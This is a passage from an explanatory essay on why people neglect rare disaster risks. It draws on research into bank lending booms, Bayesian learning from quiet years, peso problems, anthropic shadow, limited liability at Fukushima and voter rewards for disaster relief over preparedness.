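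Caution fades here as the news improves, whereas in Guttentag and Herring's account it fades as time passes. People should therefore neglect the risk most in a boom, and there is no distortion if nothing changes their estimates.

### Bank lending and later crashes

Bank shareholders are a good test of this prediction because they have a strong reason to look out for trouble. They often lose heavily in a financial crisis, while governments protect many depositors and other creditors. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured how fast bank lending had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years, compared with each country's own past. They counted a crash when bank shares returned at least 30 percent less than short-term interest rates in a single quarter.

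The table shows what followed when lending growth was one standard deviation higher.

| Period after the lending growth | Usual chance of a crash | Increase in that chance | Change in average return on bank shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0% | 2.7 points | −3.2 points |
| 2 years | 13.9% | 3.3 points | −6.0 points |
| 3 years | 19.3% | 5.4 points | −11.4 points |

More frequent crashes alone would not show that shareholders had neglected the risk. Shareholders who recognized the risk would have paid less for the shares and earned higher average returns as compensation. Instead, their average returns were lower. A few unlucky crashes don't seem to explain this, because the median three-year return also fell, by 7.7 points.

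When lending growth was above the 95th percentile of a country's past record, bank shares returned 37.3 percent less than short-term interest over the next three years. Baron and Xiong use logarithmic returns, so the shortfall is about 31 percent in ordinary terms. The estimate is based on only 19 observations, some of them from different countries in the same crisis. When they grouped the lending booms into separate historical episodes and weighted each one equally, the average was −18.0 percent, which is borderline statistically significant. That average was similar (−17.4 percent) for 1950 to 2003, which leaves out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. Outcomes also varied widely, and in the three years after a Japanese lending boom in 1962, bank shares beat short-term interest by 46 percent.

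The lending figures were public at the time. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictable Financial Crises* that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three was 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. A shareholder could therefore have seen warning signs even if the country had not had a crisis for decades.

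If shareholders were more willing to take risks during booms, they would accept a smaller reward for holding bank shares, but not an expected loss compared with safe short-term lending. The results do not show whether shareholders ignored the possibility of a crash or considered it but underestimated its likelihood.

The main objection is that banks may see the danger and lend anyway. Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter (2023), in *Foreseen Risks*, model banks that forecast correctly and can borrow cheaply because the government guarantees their deposits. In good times, access to cheap borrowing is worth a lot, so banks avoid risks that might bankrupt them. As the outlook worsens, that access loses value and risky loans become more attractive. In the model, lending rises before a crisis because banks expect trouble, which reproduces the link between fast lending and later crashes in bank shares.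 In the data, Gomes and colleagues also find that household debt predicts later GDP growth only in countries and periods with deposit insurance.

This explains the crashes better than it explains the poor average returns, since shareholders who foresaw the danger could have sold. Gomes and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not explain why lending was high while credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) were very low between about 2004 and 2007. Corporate bonds, which deposit insurance does not cover, provide further evidence of neglect. Using more than 40 years of data, Sørensen (2022) found that when investors demanded little extra yield for credit risk, riskier bonds later earned less than safer ones.

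### From securities to physical technology

Neglect can cause over-investment without financial engineering. If the example paper's project paid $1.15 in growth instead of $1.10, an investor who ignored the recession would expect $1.03 for each dollar and would build it without selling any claims, even though the true average would be only $0.88. Over-investment in securities can also lead to physical over-investment. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that some of the housing built in the decade before 2007 may have been wasteful construction that helped meet the demand for mortgage securities.

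Investors have already spent the money by the time the bad news arrives. The owner of a security can sell it at a lower price, which passes any further loss to someone else but does not recover what went into the project. The owner of a factory may not find a buyer at all. A project has to return more than $1 to be worth building, but once built it only has to cover its running costs, so even $0.40 in a recession is better than nothing. The owner may therefore keep running a plant that nobody with full information would have built.

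The harm can also depend on how widely people use something. In the example, 0.32 claims per dollar are perfectly safe, but issuing another 0.32 makes all of them unsafe because they share the same backing. A pollutant can similarly be harmless in small amounts and dangerous in large ones. Even when each unit does the same harm, the total harm depends on how many are in use when people recognise the problem. If that number grows by 30 percent a year, a ten-year delay means almost 14 times as many units in use.

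Neglecting a risk can do more harm with physical technologies than with securities. Once investors recognise the risk in a security, its price falls and they stop buying new issues. But a product may injure people who neither bought it nor invested in it, and its sales may not fall unless the law makes the producer pay. The damage can also exceed everything that investors put in. Suppose the worst outcome of the $1.15 project returned nothing and cost other people $5 for every dollar invested. Society would then lose on average from building it if the chance of that outcome were above about 0.45 percent, or 1 in 220. At that probability, investors who did not have to pay for the damage would still expect a profit, even after accounting for the worst outcome.

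## The view that a careful learner would be surprised too

In the models above, people over-invest because they leave out an outcome or exaggerate the news. People who count and reason correctly can also over-invest when their record is short, because most 20-year periods do not include a once-a-century disaster.

### How much of the laboratory effect is chance

In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students who learned about gambles by pressing buttons chose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they were. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, examined why. The students might have drawn unrepresentative samples, misjudged what they saw, or judged it correctly but given the rare outcomes too little weight. The first explanation is statistical, and the other two are psychological.

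In one of the problems, students chose between two buttons, one with a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points and the other with a 25 percent chance of 3 points. The first is worth slightly more on average. But if 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will never see the 32 points, and only 10 will never see the 3 points. For about 73 people, only the second button will have paid. Choosing that button is sensible, yet the original analysis counts it as underweighting a rare event.

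Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and compared each choice with the predictions of prospect theory, in which people overweight rare events. When they used the true odds, the theory predicted only 27 percent of the samplers' choices. With the frequencies each student had seen, it predicted 69 percent, compared with 63 percent for students who had read the odds. In a replication, 46 students at Ben Gurion University also estimated the probabilities after sampling, and their estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the frequencies they had seen. Fox and Hadar concluded that sampling error explained almost the whole effect.

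*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) tested this by removing the sampling error. Some of the 121 students in Boston drew every ball, one at a time, from two boxes of 100, and most kept a tally on paper. The others read the odds. One box offered a rare large prize, such as a 10 percent chance of $40, and the other offered a smaller, likelier prize. The researchers had adjusted the size of the smaller prize until each student was roughly indifferent between the two. The rare prize was chosen by 56 percent of those who read the odds and 38 percent of those who had seen every ball. One weakness is that the researchers used stated odds to find each student's point of indifference, so it may not apply to someone learning from draws.

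They also reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose between two buttons 400 times. They kept only the participants, roughly half, who had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied. In four of the six problems, this made no significant difference to the choices. In the other two, people chose the better option more often, but still less than half the time. A further experiment has the same design and results as Barron and Yechiam's, in which students overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway. Every student saw the same sequence, with a loss in exactly 15 of 100 rounds, so unlucky samples cannot explain the result.

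Sampling error therefore seems to explain most of the gap when people take a few draws and choose once, but there is another cause when they choose repeatedly. Barron and Ursino also cite a 2008 study by Rakow, Demes and Newell in which the underweighting disappeared when people watched outcomes instead of drawing them. If that holds outside the laboratory, an analyst reading a list of past crises may weigh them better than a trader who has worked through many quiet years.

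### What a careful learner should conclude from quiet years

Even someone who reasons perfectly should worry less as quiet years pass. How much less depends on how soon a disaster would have been likely to happen.

Let μ be the initial probability that an activity can cause a disaster at all. If it can, suppose the disaster has a constant hazard rate of λ per year. Divide t years into n short intervals, each with a λt/n chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. If the activity is harmless, the chance of t quiet years is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of these two chances:

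odds after t quiet years = μ/(1 − μ) × e^(−λt)

With an initial probability of 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9. The table converts the later odds back into probabilities.

| Quiet years | Probability of danger if λ = 0.05 | Probability of danger if λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.3% |

Twenty quiet years are fairly reassuring about a disaster that would come every 20 years on average, but provide very little evidence about one that would come every 200.

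Suppose there are 1,000 new products, 100 of which are dangerous, each with a disaster rate λ of 0.05 per year. After 20 years, about 63 of the dangerous products have caused a disaster and 37 have not. The 900 harmless products also have clean records, so 37 of the 937 products with clean records are dangerous, or 3.9 percent. A regulator who gives each of the 937 a 3.9 percent chance of being dangerous has made no mistake, even though 37 of them can still cause a disaster.

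Usually nobody knows λ either. Suppose the regulator starts with a 5 percent probability that a product is dangerous with a λ of 0.05, and another 5 percent that it is dangerous with a λ of 0.005. After 50 quiet years, the first probability has fallen to 0.4 percent, but the second only to 4.1 percent. Most of the remaining probability of danger is then for the lower λ, which further quiet years will do little to rule out.

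Careful learners and forgetful people both lower their estimates of a risk during quiet years, so the difference between them should be clearer after a disaster. One disaster proves to a careful learner that the activity is dangerous, and later quiet years can lower the estimate of how often disasters happen but can't undo that proof. The homeowners Gallagher studied behaved differently, since the effect of a flood on their insurance purchases had disappeared after nine years.

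### How one crisis can change beliefs for decades

*The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) models a US economy in which people estimate the probability of shocks of every size each year from the data so far, as a statistician would, then decide how much to invest, borrow and work. Their estimate is essentially a smoothed histogram. Each past shock adds a little probability to shocks of similar size, and no observation ever drops out.

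The main shock in the model is a change in the value of firms' buildings and equipment. Kozlowski and colleagues divide each year's value by the value expected from the previous year's value, new investment and normal wear, after adjusting for prices. A result of 1 means no surprise. The US figures stayed fairly close to 1 from 1950 to 2007, then fell to 0.93 in 2008 and 0.84 in 2009, mainly because commercial property lost value. With data up to 2007, people in the model put the chance of a figure below 0.90 at almost zero. When the 2008 and 2009 figures are added, the histogram has a new hump at its low end, and they put the chance at about 2.5 percent a year.

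That belief then lasts, because ordinary years contain little information about extreme ones. By a simple count, one extreme year in 60 gives an estimated frequency of 1.7 percent, and 30 more quiet years lower it only to 1 in 90, or 1.1 percent. In the simulations, output over the following decades is almost the same whether or not another crisis happens.

Fear of another crash makes borrowing more expensive in the model because lenders expect more bankruptcies. In the long run, output is 10.6 percent lower than under the 2007 beliefs, and the capital stock is 15 percent lower. Actual US output in 2014 was about 12 percent below its earlier trend. If people in the model already know the post-crisis odds, they learn nothing from the crash, and the economy gradually recovers as firms rebuild. But the size of the effect depends heavily on other assumptions. Without corporate debt, output falls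 by only 4.4 percent.

Before 2008, firms in the model held about 18 percent more capital than they would have chosen under the later estimate of tail risk. They may have over-invested even though they had used all their data. But the later estimate could also be wrong, because data that have just come to include a rare disaster may overstate how often such disasters happen.

A careful learner probably would not have put the chance near zero in 2007 either. By the rule of three, 58 years without such a fall in value are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 5 percent. If the true chance had been 2.5 percent every year, there would still have been a 23 percent chance of seeing no such fall in that time. The smoothed histogram gives almost no probability to values far from any past observation, which is close to the neglect that this view is supposed to avoid assuming. Kozlowski and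 colleagues suggest a fuller Bayesian version as future work and expect similar results as long as people start out very unsure about extreme events.

Option prices are another reason for doubt. Investors can buy options that pay out if share prices collapse, and the prices of those options imply odds of a collapse. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, the implied chance of a return at least 30 percentage points below average rose from 9.3 percent in 1990–2007 to 11.2 percent in 2010–15. That rise of 1.9 points is close to the model's 1.6, but the chance in the model starts from zero. Implied odds overstate the risk investors expect, because people pay extra for protection against bad times. Even so, investors were already paying for protection against a crash before 2008.

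### Dangers that are in prices but missing from the data

A short record can also mislead researchers about investors who have judged a danger correctly. Economists call this a *peso problem*. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (Obstfeld, 1987) credits Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing its effect on tests of whether markets forecast well. Rogoff used futures prices for the Mexican peso from before its devaluation in August 1976.

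Suppose a currency has a 5 percent chance each month of losing 20 percent of its value. The forward price, for delivery in a month, should then be 1 percent below today's price. In any month without a devaluation, that forward price will prove 1 percent too low. The chance of two years without a devaluation is 29 percent. An economist who studied only those two years would see 24 errors in the same direction and might conclude that traders were irrationally pessimistic. A longer sample would include devaluations, when the forward price is 19 percent too high, and the errors would average zero.

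Forecasts can even get the direction of a currency's movement wrong. In Obstfeld's model, traders expect a currency to fall because the government may expand the money supply. The longer the government doesn't, the less likely they think it is, and the currency rises. Between 1975 and 1985, forward prices tended to mispredict the direction in which the dollar moved against four major currencies. Obstfeld treats the peso problem as one possible reason, along with compensation for risk and speculative bubbles, though he considers bubbles unlikely.

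The *carry trade*, in which investors borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in those with high rates, has been profitable on average. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, argue that the profits reflect a danger missing from the data. They think the missing event matters more because it would come when investors need money especially badly than because the loss would be huge. Corsetti and Marin find that a century of currency data is consistent with a risk of disaster that changes over time.

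Researchers can explain almost any odd price as a peso problem, by supposing that investors feared a disaster that has not happened yet. Data from other countries can help test such explanations. In *Peso Problem Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies*, Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001) asked whether investors in US bonds had reasonably expected more periods of high interest rates than occurred. They used interest rates from seven countries to estimate how common such periods were. This considerably weakened the evidence that investors had forecast badly, but it did not fully explain the US data, so they also had to assume that the extra return investors demanded for holding long-term bonds varied over time.

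If these explanations are right, some investors who seem to earn unusually high returns are being paid for bearing the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. Newcomers who judge the investment by its record may mistake that payment for riskless profit and invest too much. The low returns that Baron and Xiong found on bank shares after lending booms are harder to explain this way, because a sample with too few disasters would make average returns look too high.

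### Disasters that leave no survivors

Some disasters are missing from the record because nobody would have been left to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we therefore underestimate how common such disasters are. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period of prehistory, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

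Suppose an eruption occurs on 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth, and people survive on only 50 of those 500 but on all the others. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50 have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. In general, if the chance of the event is P and the chance of surviving it is Q, the share of survivors with the event in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If Q is zero, no survivor finds such an event in their past, however common it is.

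Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. For example, nobody could find evidence that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit Earth in the past million years, because we would not exist if one had. Counting asteroids with telescopes largely avoids this problem.

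In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that this argument leaves out the evidence our survival provides. People are less likely to survive for long on a planet with frequent eruptions, so long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Extending the example shows how this offsets the original effect. Suppose there are 100,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, and another 100,000 where it is 1 in 11. The chance of surviving each eruption is still 10 percent.

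| After 11 periods | Eruption chance of 1 in 2 | Eruption chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with survivors | 139 | 39,104 |
| Planets with survivors and exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Survivors on the more dangerous planets find about one eruption in 11 periods on average, as Ćirković and colleagues predict, but there are very few such survivors. Anyone who finds exactly one eruption in 11 periods is about 70 times as likely to live on a planet where the true chance is also 1 in 11 as on one of the more dangerous ones.

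Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have seen Earth's people die out, but she sees the same record as Jack, who lives there. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate because it should depend on the evidence they have, not the evidence they could have had. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once the inhabitants know their history, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

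Thomas's argument seems better to me, but it depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason about an event that affects how many people exist. Even if the argument is right, ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. Following ten people from youth would be much more informative. An investor who judges the risks of banking only by banks that are still open makes the same mistake.

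Long survival can be strong evidence that a risk is low if the danger has been present throughout. Thomas discusses an estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. By the same e^(−λt) calculation as before, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. A new technology has no comparable record.

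### Why people did not use longer and foreign records

If short records are the whole explanation, better data must have been unavailable or irrelevant. Some of it was unavailable, since the series that Kozlowski and colleagues use for their main shock begins in 1950. They tried to extend it backwards using output, unemployment, share prices and house prices, but the results missed known crises and made 1929 and 1930 look only slightly bad. However, investors in 2007 could know about the Great Depression without that series.

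Kozlowski and colleagues therefore invented a longer record. They reused the postwar data for 1890 to 1949, but made the shocks of 1929 and 1930 as bad as those of 2008 and 2009. With this record, a new crash reduces output as much at first as it does with the postwar data alone, and only slightly less in the long run. If people give each observation 1 percent less weight for every year of its age, the long-run difference almost disappears.

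This experiment tests how people respond after a crash more than whether they should have been surprised by it. One year as bad as 2009 in the 118 years from 1890 to 2007 would have given a simple estimate of the annual risk of about 0.8 percent. Discounting older data by 1 percent a year lowers that only to about 0.7 percent. Both estimates are well below the 2.5 percent that people in the model believe after the crisis, but high enough to justify planning for a crash.

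Someone who discounts old disasters because conditions have changed must discount old quiet years too, so discounting the past can justify uncertainty about a crash but not confidence that one won't happen. For 1930 to count only 5 percent as much as 2007, a learner would have to discount data by almost 4 percent a year. The whole record would then be worth only about 26 years of current data. Even if it contained no disasters, the yearly chance of one could be as high as about 11 percent by the rule of three.

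Foreign data could have filled some of the gap. Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a financial crisis in normal times at about 7 percent over three years, or roughly 2.4 percent a year. They published this estimate long after 2008, and a crisis in another country may be poor evidence about the United States. But many of the foreign crises were already well known, and an investor could have used them to question an estimate of almost zero.

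Collecting and interpreting such records takes time and money. Guttentag and Herring point out that firms have little reason to pay for this if they think they can get out cheaply when the danger rises, or if they expect the government to rescue them. Managers have even less reason if their pay depends on short-term results and they expect to change jobs before the next shock. Such firms have a short record partly by choice, and a longer one might not have changed how much they lent.

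## The view that decision-makers know the risk and do not bear its cost

A manager can also take on a tail risk knowingly. Guttentag and Herring, who also write about disaster myopia, say that an expected government rescue or pay for short-term results can lead to excessive risk even when nobody misjudges the probability.

### A manager who knows the odds

Fund managers' pay can reward them for taking risks that investors don't see, as Rajan (2005) explained in *The Greenspan Era*. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries and had little to gain from taking chances. Modern fund managers earn much more when returns are high, partly because new investors bring them money, and lose less when returns are poor, because dissatisfied investors are slow to leave. Tail risks are the easiest to hide, since they rarely show up in periodic reports. Rajan gives the example of a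 manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default and collects premiums that investors can mistake for evidence of skill until the borrower defaults.

Suppose a fund earns $2 million a year for guaranteeing a loan. The chance of default is 4 percent a year, and a default would cost the fund $60 million. The manager knows these figures, takes 20 percent of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss.

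| | Year without default (96%) | Year with default (4%) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | +$0.4 million | $0 | +$0.384 million |
| Investors | +$1.6 million | −$58 million | −$0.784 million |
| Both together | +$2 million | −$58 million | −$0.4 million |

The guarantee loses money on average, but the manager gains $384,000 a year from it and has an 82 percent chance of getting through five years without a default. Fear of dismissal would deter the manager only if losing the job cost more than $9.6 million. A stake in the fund would have the same effect only if the manager owned more than about 49 percent of it.

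Investors could write contracts that discourage managers from taking these risks, but Rajan thinks they have too little reason to. Good short-term results attract new money, which reduces existing investors' share of the fund's costs. Investors also struggle to penalize a manager after a crash that hurts every fund, since the manager can blame the market and find another job. This encourages managers to copy each other's investments, which also keeps them from falling far behind their peers.

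### Limited liability, rescue and competition

A company's owners can have the same incentive as its managers. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they have put into a company but don't owe the rest of its debts. Suppose a company with $20 million of capital sells the $2 million guarantee. In a default it owes $60 million but can pay only $22 million, so the lender who bought the guarantee loses the other $38 million. The company's owners gain $2 million in 96 years out of 100 and lose $20 million in the other four, for an average gain of $1.12 million a year.

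A lender who understood this would refuse to pay $2 million for the guarantee, since a 4 percent chance of receiving $22 million is worth only about $0.9 million. But if the lender expects the government to cover the shortfall, the seller's lack of capital no longer matters. Guttentag and Herring add that banks are more likely to be rescued if they take risks similar to their rivals', because a government can let one bank fail more easily than all of them.

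People who never agreed to bear a risk can't charge for it. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer applies this to Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant that melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. He argues that Tepco built its reactors as it did because limited liability meant it would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. Nuclear operators routinely risk causing more damage than they can pay for, which most companies seldom do.

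Competition can then drive out the sellers who would pay in full, even when nobody has forgotten the risk. A company able to cover the whole $60 million needs a premium of $2.4 million to break even. The company with $20 million of capital breaks even at about $0.83 million, and a lender who expects a rescue will choose the cheaper one. There is a 66 percent chance that ten years will pass without a default, and by then the company that could pay in full may have no customers left.

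International lending in the 1970s was open to this kind of competition. Guttentag and Herring cite estimates that at least a thousand banks were active in the international interbank market in 1980, and that an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for syndicated international loans between 1973 and 1980. In a 1982 survey, 70 percent of respondents called aggressive pricing by newcomers a very important reason for shrinking profit margins on loans. The survey does not show whether the newcomers underestimated the risk or expected someone else to bear the losses.

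Changes in marital property law allow a cleaner test, because they reduced some bankers' liability without giving them new information about the economy. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England between 1867 and 1880, when these laws limited the liability of newly married bankers. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Youth alone would not explain this pattern, though recently married bankers may have been younger, with less experience of earlier crises, which would fit disaster myopia.

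### Why the emergency manual was empty

After the earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima, workers needed to release pressure from the Unit 1 reactor. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting a reactor without electricity, so they improvised through the night. By about 2:30 the next afternoon, the pressure had begun to fall. Shortly afterwards, a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

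Written instructions would have cost almost nothing compared with the plant. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, suggest that the scarce resource was attention. In their model, people must decide in advance how to act in normal times and in a rare emergency. They know how likely the emergency is but are unsure of the best response to it. They divide a fixed amount of attention between the two situations, and each unit they give to one cuts the expected loss from a wrong response in that situation by three quarters.

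People do best by dividing their attention so that the probability of a situation, multiplied by the expected loss from mistakes in it, is the same for every situation. If an emergency is a thousand times less likely than normal times, they will accept average losses from mistakes that are a thousand times as large in the emergency. A company can therefore run smoothly in normal times and still handle an emergency very badly.

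Suppose the emergency has a 1 percent chance, mistakes do equal harm in both situations, and people start out equally unsure about both. With 5 units of attention, they give about 4.2 to normal times and 0.8 to the emergency. This removes 99.7 percent of the expected loss from mistakes in normal times but only 69 percent in the emergency. With fewer than about 3.3 units, they don't think about the emergency at all.

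Even someone who bore every loss would prepare less for an emergency than for normal conditions, so a manual that omits the emergency is not enough to prove bad incentives. Limited liability makes the neglect worse. Because people are less prepared for the emergency, their mistakes in it are more likely to cost more than the most they can lose, so preparing for it mainly saves money for others. The proof assumes that the limit on losses is not too generous and that mistakes are equally costly in both situations.

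Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) call such people "consciously unprepared" in the published version of *Lack of preparation for rare events*. They differ from the local thinkers in Gennaioli and colleagues' model, who never consider the bad outcome.

How well the model explains Fukushima depends on how rare the disaster was. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt treat it as a low-probability event that Tepco knew was possible, since some of its officials attended a 2009 safety meeting that discussed a similar earthquake and tsunami in 869. Ramseyer says that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike the coast every century. At that rate, about 1 percent a year, the chance of one during 40 years of operation would be one in three. If Ramseyer is right, rarity explains less of why the instructions were missing, which leaves more for limited liability to explain.

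Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also use Greece's debt crisis as an example. They estimate from the price of insurance against default that the chance of a Greek default within a year averaged 0.2 percent before September 15, 2008, and 3 percent from then until the first rescue loan in May 2010. European officials spent months on the interest rate and conditions for a loan, but Maćkowiak and Wiederholt know of no planning for an orderly default in that time. Preparations began only in late 2010. The officials' losses from failure were limited, as the model requires, but they may also have feared that news of such planning would frighten lenders.

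Plans for rare events can also be useless. *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks* (Ballesteros and Kunreuther, 2018) draws on interviews at more than 100 large US companies. One large retailer had prepared for an H5 flu virus after an outbreak of bird flu, but the next outbreak was an H1 strain and the plan didn't apply. A manager with correct beliefs would account for the chance that a plan won't apply, and would plan less.

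### Votes for relief and for preparation

Elected officials, like shareholders protected by limited liability, can leave losses to others, because a flood may come long after they have left office. How much they gain from preparing for it depends on the voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief or on preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings and the party's previous result in each county.

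Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The gain seemed to come only from relief paid directly to individuals, not from collective relief such as clearing debris.

Spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. In the three years before the 1988 election, relief spending was $5.00 per person and preparedness spending was $1.41. Before the 2004 election, relief spending was $68.18 per person and preparedness spending was $0.53. The preparedness figure rises to $3.55 if it includes grants to fire departments that were mostly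 a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that this balance was very wasteful. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within four years. Because flood defences last longer than that, Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, assuming that the defences lose 6 percent of their value each year and discounting future savings at 4 percent. This raised the estimated saving to about $15 per dollar.

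The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a four-year saving of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, though even the low end exceeds the spending. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the government may have chosen the most urgent ones first, so further projects would probably save less. At the average return, spending another $291 million on preparedness would have brought a net benefit of about $4 billion but no votes, while spending it on relief would have gained almost 11,000 votes.

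Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that election results don't measure whether voters want preparedness. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at real ballot measures. Those on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did.

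They suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. This would reconcile the surveys with Healy and Malhotra's results, since voters can't reward a levee they don't know about. Healy and Malhotra found that bigger projects won no more votes than smaller ones, but did not measure news coverage. They did find a hint that publicity helps. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave grants to selected communities and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could be the reason.

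Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on that study, argues that legislators could improve their chances of reelection by acting on voters' support for preparedness. If so, some politicians underprepare because they misjudge how voters would respond, rather than because they misjudge the risk of floods.

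### How incentives and neglect reinforce each other

Guttentag and Herring argue that expecting a rescue also contributes to disaster myopia, because it leaves banks little reason to look for evidence that might correct their optimism. A 2011 Common Dreams commentary on Fukushima and finance went further, saying that when others bear the consequences of mistakes, "the incentives favour self-delusion."

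Even careful learners prepare less for an emergency as years without one lower their estimate of the risk. In one version of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, people's estimate of the chance of an emergency in each period falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent after 100 periods without one. When an emergency comes, the estimate jumps back to about 1 percent and people give emergencies much more attention.

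People who understand a risk can also profit from those who neglect it. The fund manager's guarantee is profitable only while investors mistake the premiums for skill. If investors understood the risk, they would withdraw their money or change the manager's pay. The incentive explanation therefore requires other people to be mistaken, except where the losses fall on taxpayers or neighbours who cannot refuse them.

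Voters' attention can change politicians' incentives in the same way. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb." California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, and supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real decline was probably smaller, but a politician who began a ten-year levee project in 2006 could not count on voters still caring when it was finished.

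### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

We would expect people who knew about a danger to protect themselves from it, so executives who kept their wealth in their own company's shares, as some bankers did before 2008, probably did not expect it to collapse. But they may have known the risk and taken it anyway, because it can be profitable even for someone who shares the loss. In the example above, a manager who owned 20 percent of the fund would still gain about $227,000 a year on average from a guarantee that could one day cost them $11.6 million. To judge whether the executives knew, we would have to compare their losses with the bonuses they had already collected.

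Personal trades are better evidence of what managers believe when the managers are free to trade. A manager who sells their own shares, or buys protection against a crash, while the company takes on more risk probably hasn't forgotten that a crash is possible. Keeping the shares is weaker evidence that a manager overlooked the risk, since many executives can't sell without breaking their contracts or alarming investors. Managers may also sell for innocent reasons, such as diversifying their savings.

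Internal documents can show what people discussed before they knew the outcome. A memo that estimates the loss and recommends going ahead supports the incentive explanation. A missing record is harder to interpret, since a bank may have no file on a danger because nobody thought of it or because nobody wanted to know. The banks' missing figures on foreign debts in the 1970s fit both explanations.

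Sometimes people know the danger, bear much of the cost and still take the risk. The Medici, who owned one of the great banks of the fifteenth century, were so wary of lending to rulers that they banned it in the agreements setting up their branches. They later made exceptions, and defaults by Charles the Bold of Burgundy and Edward IV of England contributed to the bank's decline. The profits had seemed large, and rulers usually repaid small debts. A long run of repayments might explain the Medici's loans better than ignorance of the danger or the use of other people's money.

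## The view that rare dangers are often overweighted

The explanations so far all predict too little protection against rare disasters. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, warn of the opposite mistake. They argue that most terrible outcomes are very unlikely, but that fear makes people neglect the odds. People then overestimate the benefit of precautions, and both families and governments overreact. This can lead to deaths as well as wasted money, because people may go without a vaccine, a medical device or heating that would have protected them.

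### How a 5 percent chance can count as 11 percent

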